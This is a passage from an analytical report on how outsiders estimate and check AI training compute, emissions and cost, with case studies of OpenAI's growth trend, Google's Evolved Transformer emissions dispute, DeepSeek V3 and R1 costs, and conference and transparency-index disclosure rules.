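The public table makes it easy to test how much this one value matters. It includes 14 of OpenAI's 15 systems, all except the speech recognition model DeepSpeech2. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their compute gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months. (Where the table has several versions of a system, this calculation uses Dropout on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152.) Changing only AlphaGo Zero's value back to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP shortens the doubling time to 4.0 months. Readers couldn't have run this test properly from OpenAI's post, because it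 shows the values for the last three systems only as dots on a chart.

Public data may go unchecked. Sevilla and colleagues reported that they had received few suggested corrections since releasing the dataset, and they expected uncorrected mistakes to be a significant source of error.

### The growth rate now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. For all notable models since 2010, the page's headline rate is 4.4 times a year, but its results table gives 4.7, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. All of these rates are much closer to the 2022 estimate than to OpenAI's.

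The difference between 11.5-fold and 5-fold growth a year compounds quickly. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, starting from OpenAI's implied value, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less. OpenAI did not predict that the trend would last that long. It warned in its post that past trends can't show how long growth will continue, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term.

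Cost forecasts still used the 2018 rate. Sevilla and colleagues cite a January 2022 report in which Lohn and Musser projected training costs using the 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that such growth was unsustainable. With a longer doubling time, training becomes unaffordable later, even if every other assumption stays the same.

### The emissions of an architecture search

The second estimate concerns a single project. In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang at Google published the Evolved Transformer, a language model design. They found it through neural architecture search, in which a program generates many candidate designs, trains each one for a while, drops the weak ones and varies the strong ones. The search went through about 15,000 candidates and 979 million training steps. At each step, a model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters.

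Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the energy use and emissions of this search and several ordinary training runs. They multiplied hours by power draw and the average data centre overhead for 2018 (1.58), then by the average emissions of US electricity (0.954 pounds of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour).

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" based its estimate of the search's running time on the larger version of the Transformer, which takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips. At that speed, the search's 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. With a power draw of 1,515 watts for the whole machine, multiplied by 1.58 for data center overhead, the search would use 656,347 kWh and emit 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of CO2 equivalent. At cloud prices, it would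 have cost between $0.94 million and $3.2 million.

Two years later Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times less. Most of the group worked at Google, and it included all three developers of the Evolved Transformer. They broke the difference down as follows (the running totals are calculated from their inputs):

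| Correction | Reduction | Emissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | | 284 tons |
| Each candidate trained on one chip instead of eight | 8× | 35.5 tons |
| Smaller model, so each step took less time | 2.3× | 15.2 tons |
| Google's TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.3× | 4.6 tons |
| Overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4× | 3.2 tons |
| Electricity mix in Georgia instead of the US average | almost none | 3.2 tons |

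The first two corrections concern the search procedure. To save time and money, Google's researchers trained the candidates on a small stand-in task, with the base version of the Transformer and an eighth of the text per step, and scaled up only the best designs. Strubell and colleagues assumed the candidates were trained on the full-size task. This assumption alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high, and correcting it removes 96% of the excess tons.

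The hardware correction accounts for both speed and power. A TPU v2 did the search work about 3.6 times as fast as a P100 but drew 208 watts, compared with the 189 that Strubell and colleagues had estimated per P100. Patterson and colleagues also used the energy overhead of the Georgia data centre where the search had run. The electricity there was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so none of the reduction came from cleaner energy.

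One of the original inputs, the power drawn per chip, was too low. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per chip on a P100 system running the larger Transformer, though they counted more equipment than Strubell and colleagues had. With that figure, the original estimate would have been about 440 tons for the search as Strubell and colleagues imagined it.

### What an outsider could have corrected

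Patterson and colleagues could reconstruct the 626,155-pound estimate exactly because Strubell and colleagues had reported the number of steps, the training speed, the chips, the overhead and the emissions factor. The 2019 table also contained a sign of an error. Its row for P100s amounts to 2.19 million chip-hours, while its row for the same search on TPUs gives 32,623 hours on a single chip. If both rows described the same work, one TPU would have to be as fast as 67 P100s, but Patterson and colleagues list peak speeds that differ by a factor of only 2.4.

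The cause is that the two rows assume different models. For the TPU row, Strubell and colleagues used the training time Google's paper gave for its base model, ten hours per 300,000 steps. That gives 32,633 hours, which Patterson and colleagues also calculated, so the printed 32,623 seems to be a typo.

The row also puts the search's cloud computing cost at $44,055 to $146,848, about a twentieth of the $0.94–3.2 million range for P100s. This lower range already assumed the right model and chip, and the correction to emissions doesn't affect it. It is the appropriate 2019 estimate of the search's cost, because nobody ran the search on P100s. Its lower bound is hard to reproduce from the text, though, because a footnote gives the lowest TPU price as $1.46 an hour, while $44,055 works out to $1.35 an hour.

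Strubell and colleagues left the emissions blank in the TPU row because they could find no public information on the chip's power draw. Patterson and colleagues have since published its rated power of 280 watts. Using that figure with the 32,633 hours and the original averages for overhead and electricity, the estimate is about 6 tons, which is twice Google's figure instead of 88 times.

An outsider could therefore in principle have found the largest error from published papers. This would have been difficult because, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledge, the necessary details were scattered over several subsections of Google's paper. To explain the remaining factor of almost 5, an outsider would have needed Google to provide the location of the data centre, its electricity mix in the month of the search and the measured power of the chips.

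### The replies on both sides

On Bender and Hanna's podcast, in *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023), Strubell responded that the estimate had used the information available at the time and that Google had not disclosed the numbers. Strubell also pointed to the blank cells for TPU emissions and said that the paper had been clear about which hardware and electricity it assumed. In a Twitter thread, Strubell called Google's figures "technically more correct", but said this was mainly because Google had access to proprietary information.

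This is a good defence of the hardware and data centre assumptions, because Strubell and colleagues stated them openly and averages were a reasonable choice when the real values were secret. It is a weaker defence of the search procedure, which accounts for most of the error and which Google had described, though awkwardly. Patterson (2023) divides the error the same way in a set of slides, attributing a factor of about 5 to the hardware and data centre and 19 to the search.

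The two groups also disagreed about what readers took from the estimate. Patterson and colleagues say the popular press reported the emissions of the search as those of training one model. Google's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (2022) explains that developers typically run a search once for a type of problem and can reuse the design in thousands of applications. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer for one later model, the chatbot Meena, saved 48.5 tons of emissions, 15 times as much as the search produced.

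Strubell and colleagues did separate the two, reporting 192 pounds of emissions for training the larger Transformer and 626,155 with the search. But both numbers appear in their opening table under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", close to a figure of 126,000 pounds for the lifetime of a car. A journalist reading quickly could easily conclude that training a model emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes.

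The figure of 3.2 tons has stood since 2021, and Google repeated it in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Outsiders can check the arithmetic but not Google's figures for measured power and carbon intensity. Strubell accepts the correction but objects to the wider conclusion, because one wrong estimate for one search is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies have trained since.

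The two groups largely agree on disclosure. Strubell and colleagues had asked researchers to report training time and computing resources. Patterson and colleagues agreed, and asked developers of compute-intensive models to publish their energy use and emissions too. Strubell recalls urging Patterson's group to report the actual numbers, and the group thanks Strubell for suggesting that they add data on five large models.

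Google followed the advice in its next architecture search. *Primer* (2021) reports in an appendix that the search used 1,145.8 chip-days on TPU v2s, with an overhead of 1.08 and 0.336 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Readers can use these inputs to scale the 3.2 tons and get 2.06 tons for the search.

The same appendix gives a total of 29.26 tons for two large training runs. Its inputs are 343 watts per chip, 71,800 chip-hours per run, the same overhead, and 0.055 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying these inputs and counting both runs gives 2.93 tons, so the published total appears to have a misplaced decimal point.

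## DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training figure

When a developer publishes its own chip-hours, outside analysts no longer have to guess at utilization. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in December 2024 for V3, a large language model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it lists the hours for each stage on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It then multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

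| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Anyone can repeat the multiplication. DeepSeek also states that the total covers only the official training and leaves out "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part matters.)

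DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour, but it describes the cluster as its own, so it may not have paid that rate. At the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu use, the total would be $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Costs calculated from cloud prices average about twice the amortized cost of the hardware, so an owner's cost might be nearer $2.8 million. All of these totals are far below the hundreds of millions of dollars.

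### Whether the chip-hours are plausible

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the pretraining time gives the speed of each chip:

3.29 × 10^24 ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10^12 FLOP per second

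An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this is about 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts utilization at 23% because it assumes the slower PCIe version of the chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, describes the chips as the faster SXM version and gives a utilization of 39%. Its operation count includes attention, which raises the total from 222 billion to 250 billion per token.

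| Operations counted | Peak speed used (10^12 FLOP per second) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 35% |
| Six per active parameter | 1,513 (8-bit, PCIe) | 23% |
| Six per active parameter | 1,979 (8-bit, SXM) | 17% |
| Attention included | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 39% |

All four percentages describe the same run, and none requires remarkable performance from the chips. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs and thought the chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

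Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, allow another check. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for training on about 15 trillion tokens, 11 times as many hours as V3 took. DeepSeek calculates that Llama needs 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3. DeepSeek's chips therefore did only about 17% more operations per hour than Meta's. Most of the saving in chip-hours came from V3's use of fewer parameters for each token.

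Outsiders can verify the size of the model, because DeepSeek released the parameters, and Epoch AI reconstructed 653 billion of the 671 billion from a configuration file. But they can't verify the amount of training data. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, each chip would still have run at 343 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so checking the chips' speed would not reveal the difference.

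The check also cannot rule out a moderate understatement of the hours alone. If the token count is right but pretraining took twice the reported hours, utilization in 16-bit terms would be 17%, close to what Reflection AI measured for Beam. An understatement by a factor of ten would imply 3.5%, which is hard to believe for a team that worked so hard on efficiency.

The pretraining total also seems to come from a speed measurement rather than a log of hours used. It equals exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times 180,000, the rounded number of chip-hours that DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens. The later paper's 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips gives almost the same total, 2.667 million hours, but it is also a running speed reported by DeepSeek. Neither calculation would necessarily include downtime. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier state of the model, so little time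 may have been lost. If only 77% of the elapsed time had gone into useful steps, as with Beam, pretraining would have cost $6.9 million instead of $5.3 million.

### How one run became the cost of a model

Early readers mostly drew a narrow conclusion. In his December 2024 blog post *DeepSeek v3*, Willison took the report to mean that a developer could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. The disclosed figures support this for a team that already knows what to build and succeeds on the first attempt, but they don't show that DeepSeek spent only $6 million to create V3.

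On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. Investors sold technology stocks because they feared cheap Chinese models threatened companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek's new AI model is the cheapest of well-known models to run* (2026) reports that the episode also raised questions about how much American companies were spending on AI. But those companies' budgets covered experiments, staff and computing for their users as well as final training runs.

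In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls it "deceptive" to price a model by the cost of renting hardware for its final training run. He later added a note acknowledging that DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out, and explained that his criticism was mainly of the public reaction.

Lambert guesses that experiments for V3's pretraining used two to four times the reported compute. At $2 an hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million, for a total of $17 million to $28 million. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, and only one would count as the final run. It is also unclear whether V3's cost should include developing the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The cost table has no line for it.

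Lambert estimates that a year of DeepSeek's operations, including staff, costs about $500 million. This figure covers more than the training of one model, since a company's annual budget pays for several models and for serving them to users.

### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) published the best-known counter-estimate on 31 January 2025 in *DeepSeek Debates*, a post on the SemiAnalysis newsletter. They called the "$6M" headline wrong and estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

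The $1.6 billion is for a fleet of chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set it up, but news coverage compared it with the $5.6 million as if both were prices for one model. Patel and colleagues say that the two companies use the fleet for trading, research, training and serving models. They estimate that DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Running all year, that many chips would supply 438 million chip-hours. V3's training would use 0.6% of them, so SemiAnalysis's figure and DeepSeek's could both be right.

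As a rough check, dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 chips gives $32,000 per chip, including its share of the server. If Epoch AI's usual server factor of 1.64 applies, the chip alone comes to about $19,500, which is a believable price. If the total also includes 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021, the average with server falls to about $27,000.

The number of chips matters far more and is much harder to check. Patel and colleagues present it as something they "believe". Their count includes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and they mention orders for many H20s, a chip Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. They refer readers to SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model for more detail, and the rest of the post is for paying subscribers.

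The reported number of chips has also changed meaning as it circulated. Lambert attributes an estimate of 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips to Patel, alongside an estimate of 20,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Patel and colleagues give the figure as 50,000 Hopper chips and correct people who took this to mean 50,000 H100s. An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so confusing the two units could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three. A public list of chips by type, with a source for each count, would have let readers determine which unit was right.

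### The case for confidential sources

Some facts about computing are available only from people who can't speak openly. A chip supplier may know what a customer ordered but have signed a confidentiality agreement, and an employee who describes a cluster may lose their job. If analysts used only public documents, they would know least about the most secretive developers. Charging for models is also practical because subscriptions pay for staff to follow factories and shipments over several years. Clients who invest based on the estimates give the firm a reason to get them right.

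Nobody outside SemiAnalysis can re-run its $1.6 billion estimate. If DeepSeek bought fewer H20s than SemiAnalysis assumed, readers can't tell how far to lower the figure. When two firms agree, readers also can't tell whether they found separate evidence or spoke to the same person. A firm's record of past predictions helps, but a good record on Nvidia's total shipments is only indirect evidence that the firm is right about one Chinese customer.

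Analysts can reduce this problem without naming anyone by publishing their inputs and the kind of source behind each one, such as a supplier or a former employee. Others could then redo the calculation, though they would still have to trust the original count.

### OpenAI's computing budget in 2024

Epoch AI came close to this approach when it estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. Most readers can't inspect the investor documents behind the press reports it used, but every later step in the estimate is public, including the ranges for each model and a notebook with the code.

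The press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research computing, the last spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research at $2 billion for 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch AI added the two amounts and got $5 billion for research and development.

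Epoch AI then estimated the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The estimate ranges from $130 million, using all the low values, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones. Using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about $390 million. The chip count is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, which don't depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

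All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or about a tenth of the $5 billion. Epoch AI states its assumption about research spending, so readers can test it. If the $1 billion were one year's share of a cost spread over three years, research would be $3 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. If the cost were not spread, the share would be 12%. Either way, final runs are a small part of the budget. The investor documents add some uncertainty because they date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

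Denain and Wu found similar shares at MiniMax and Z.ai, where the totals are better sourced because both companies disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over four quarters. The cost of its final runs is still an estimate and depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%.

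If V3's final run had made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at these three companies, the total would have been $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover everything a company released in a year. The range overlaps with Lambert's range for V3 and is many times smaller than the price of the whole fleet.

### R1's $294,000 and a test of an outside estimate

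DeepSeek published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to a paper in the journal Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It again assumed $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
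| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table's hours come from running 512 chips for 198 hours and then for 80. DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as about four days, which makes the table slightly ambiguous, because four full days would raise the cost of the last stage to $98,000.

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 has a narrower scope than its figure for V3. The cost table leaves out the training of V3 itself, and DeepSeek mentions preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller model but gives no cost for them. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* put the training costs at $294,000 "all told". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The two disclosed figures add up to about $5.9 million, and R1's own stages account for 5% of that.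 The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that other estimates for V3 still ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1's extra training cost about $1 million, 3.4 times the figure DeepSeek later disclosed. That is fairly good for an estimate based on several inputs inferred from charts and earlier papers.

It may be partly due to luck. For the R1-Zero stage, Epoch AI assumed that the model answered 1,024 questions 64 times each at every training step, for a total of 65,536 answers, and warned that this assumption was its largest source of uncertainty. In the supplement, DeepSeek reports that a smaller model trained in a similar way answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of 512 answers. If R1-Zero had the same settings and Epoch AI's other inputs were right, the stage needed 1/128 of the compute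 Epoch AI estimated.

Over the disclosed 101,000 chip-hours, that much compute implies a speed of only 13 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip, about 1.3% of the 16-bit peak. Epoch AI had assumed the same speed as in V3's pretraining, which was 26 times faster. That assumption made the estimate 26 times too low, while the other error made it 128 times too high, so the estimate for this stage was only about five times too high. Readers can see this because Epoch AI published every step of the calculation, whereas the $1 million estimate alone would have looked reasonably accurate.

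### What later figures add

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in April 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, the larger model. The usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would cost about $16 million. This estimate is weaker than V3's because V4 has a new design and may have run at a different speed or on other chips.

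Information about DeepSeek's total spending has come from the press. Huang (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* ("DeepSeek, racing toward an IPO, is not short of money"), cites figures from the technology publication The Information. DeepSeek reportedly spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, including server rental and chip purchases. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, these are about $170 million and $1.5 billion.

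The 2025 figure suggests that Lambert's estimate of $500 million a year was too high, unless staff and other costs made up most of that total or spending fell sharply after 2024. It doesn't refute SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion, which covers equipment that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had accumulated over several years.

The 2026 figures also depend heavily on the accounting method. Huang gives revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million for the same seven months. This implies expenses of roughly 1.2 billion, about a ninth of the 11 billion in reported infrastructure spending. Most of that spending must therefore be equipment or advance payments that DeepSeek will count as expenses in later years.

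Audited accounts may soon replace some of these reports. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* says that DeepSeek plans to finish a financial report by the end of December 2026 and to file for a stock market listing then or in early 2027. If DeepSeek discloses its research computing, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, and its accounts go back to 2024, analysts will be able to compare V3's final run with the company's spending that year. The accounts might still omit chips that belong to High-Flyer.

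## Conference checklists and transparency scores

DeepSeek chose to publish the chip-hours used to train V3, which most large developers do not do for their models. Even where no law requires it, conferences and researchers press developers to publish such figures. Conferences ask authors to report their computing resources, and researchers score companies on how much they disclose.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

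NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist and include it in the same file as their paper. NeurIPS rejects submissions without one before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a sentence or two of explanation. Five of the questions cover things that a cost analyst needs:

| Subject | What authors should provide |
|---|---|
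| Reproducibility | Some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, such as code, detailed instructions or access to the model |
| Code and data | Both, with the exact command and software environment |
| Error bars | What they cover, how the authors calculated them and on what assumptions |
| Computing resources | Type of processor or cloud provider, memory, running time, and compute for each run and in total |
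| Other people's data and code | The version used and its licence |

The question about computing resources is the most useful for estimating cost because a full answer gives the chip-hours, which an analyst can multiply by a rental price without guessing the utilization or the number format. For example, an analyst can estimate the cost of MedBERT's 168 chip-hours even though its number format is missing.

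Authors should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for instance because some runs failed, but they don't have to say how much more. The checklist has no question about dollar costs. NeurIPS (2026) does require accepted papers to name outside funders, including anyone who donated chips or cloud computing, but not to state the amounts.

NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not require it. It has accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer since at least 2022 (NeurIPS, 2022), and ICML accepts it too (ICML, 2024). Reviewers can't reject a NeurIPS paper just because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

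A paper's reviewers also check its checklist answers. NeurIPS tells them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and that they need not read the supplementary material, where authors submit code, and nobody has to run that code. If an author answers "yes" and uploads a broken script, the problem will probably go unnoticed at least until publication, when the checklist appears with the paper and readers can compare the answers with the files.

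NeurIPS has stronger penalties for violating its code of ethics, including revoking a paper's publication. Under the code of ethics, every submission should come with enough information to reproduce the results. But a description of the source code or the computing resources can be sufficient, so this provision is unlikely to force anyone to release a script.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

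The best evidence on the effect of these rules comes from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected all 56,800 main-conference papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and kept the 52,328 that reported empirical work. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer seven yes-or-no questions from the text of each paper, such as whether it links to code or describes its hardware, requiring a supporting quote for each answer.

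Coakley and colleagues tested the method on 160 randomly chosen papers that they had labelled by hand. On a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms, the model scored above 90% for most variables and roughly 80% to 86% for the other three.

Over the decade, the share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share that documented at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%.

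Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less certain, because they did not re-run the papers. They applied success rates from an earlier replication study, in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. With only seven papers, the 95% interval for the success rate of papers that shared both runs from about 49% to 97%.

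To isolate the effect of the checklists, one study fitted trend lines to each item at each conference before and after the checklist was introduced. If the checklists worked, most of the 35 trends should have become steeper. Only 15 did, which is no better than chance (p = 0.84).

This test is somewhat biased against checklists because 91% of papers used open datasets by 2024, so that share could not have kept growing at its earlier pace whatever the conferences did. The share of papers with open code had more room to grow, but at NeurIPS its growth hardly changed, from 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist to 4.91 after it.

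Hardware is the exception, and for cost estimates it matters more than the other six items. Reporting grew faster at all five conferences after they introduced their rules:

| Conference | Year of introduction | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 1.05 | 1.92 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 1.62 | 2.17 |
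| ICML | 2023 | 1.56 | 7.35 |

If each line were equally likely to become steeper or flatter, all five would become steeper about 3% of the time. With seven items to choose from, at least one would show this pattern by luck 20% of the time. The small changes at AAAI, IJCAI and ICLR are therefore weak evidence, and ICML's second line has only two years of data.

The trend for NeurIPS implies an increase of almost 60 percentage points in five years, and chance is a poor explanation for a change that large. Part of the increase could come from a change in what the paper's file includes. Coakley and colleagues did not read separate supplements, and NeurIPS now puts appendices and the checklist in the same file as the paper. If authors used to describe their hardware in a separate supplement, moving that text into the main file would look like an improvement.

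The checklist probably did help, though. Naming a chip takes one sentence, and many authors may not have thought to do it until asked. But cleaning up code for release can take days, and an author who doesn't want to do it can answer "no".

Even so, the improvement helps analysts less than it seems to, because a paper can count as describing its hardware without giving the number of chips or the hours they ran. Checklists also apply only to work that developers submit to a conference, so a company that announces a model in a blog post doesn't have to fill one in. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference between academic papers and those with at least one author from industry, but the industry share of papers has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021.

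### Scoring the developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies whether or not they publish papers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Nine of them concern computing:

- compute used in the final training run
- compute used in the whole project, including experiments
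- duration of the final run
- type and amount of hardware
- who provided the hardware
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the company divided its computing between teams

Two more indicators cover the cost of building the model and the release of code to train and run it.

Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

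A developer can earn a point without publishing a number when another firm holds the information. For example, if a cloud provider knows the energy use, the developer can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

On the nine computing indicators, the average score was 26%:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
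| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Without IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, the average drops to 12%. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each scored one point, which must be for disclosing their computing provider, because nine companies disclosed it and only nine scored any points. Knowing the provider is of little use for estimating cost. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models with the highest compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least.

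Analysts may also have useful information about an item for which the index gives a developer no point. DeepSeek gets no point for the compute used in its final training run, although anyone can calculate V3's training compute from the published parameter and token counts. It also gets no point for cost, probably because the index covers the cost of building the model and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research.

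IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose that total. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Writer put its cost at $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development.

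These figures offer a rare check on the multiplier, most likely between 1.2 and 4, that Cottier and colleagues used to account for experiments. Excluding data processing, IBM's total spending was three times what it spent on the final pretraining run. For Writer, the multiplier is 1.25 if the whole $6 million went to the final run, as Wan and colleagues assume. Both multipliers are within the range, but they are so far apart that an analyst who knew only the cost of a final run would have little idea of the total.

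The average score across all 100 indicators was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the recent drop could come from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made several indicators stricter and added companies that had never taken part.

Other evidence more strongly suggests that transparency has declined. The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and emissions in 2024, but no longer publishes any of them. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

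The 2024 edition is also the strongest evidence that scores can change behaviour. In reports requested for the index, companies published new information for an average of 16.6 indicators, and several revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. But companies can decline to take part, and ten of the 23 that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 declined or did not reply and were left unscored.

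According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came without their training code, and only four had open-source training code. For some of their most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration.

Analysts can estimate training compute without the training code. The other omissions matter more because they rule out both of the usual estimation methods, leaving only indirect evidence such as benchmark scores and press reports.

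### What binds the analysts

Neither the checklist nor the index applies to most people who estimate training costs. SemiAnalysis published its DeepSeek estimate in a newsletter, Lambert published his on a blog, and Epoch AI puts many of its estimates on its website. No conference or journal has to approve these estimates before publication.

DeepSeek's cost figure for R1 is a partial exception because it appeared with a paper in Nature. The reviewers may not have asked for the figure, but publishing in the journal gave DeepSeek a reason to write a fuller account.

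Analysts who estimate training costs mostly follow rules they set themselves. Epoch AI, for example, documents its methods and invites corrections, but those corrections depend on readers with the time and knowledge to check an estimate.

Funders could demand more, for example by requiring public code and a dated copy of the data as a condition of a grant. No public condition of this kind appears to exist for any of the cost estimates discussed so far. SemiAnalysis depends on subscribers, who may prefer that nobody else can see how the firm got its numbers.

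Extending the NeurIPS checklist to cost estimates would address some of the problems in earlier cases. An analyst would have to state the database version and explain the error range. But "no because the code is proprietary" would still be an acceptable answer, so the estimates that are hardest to check might not change.

### What a data editor does in economics

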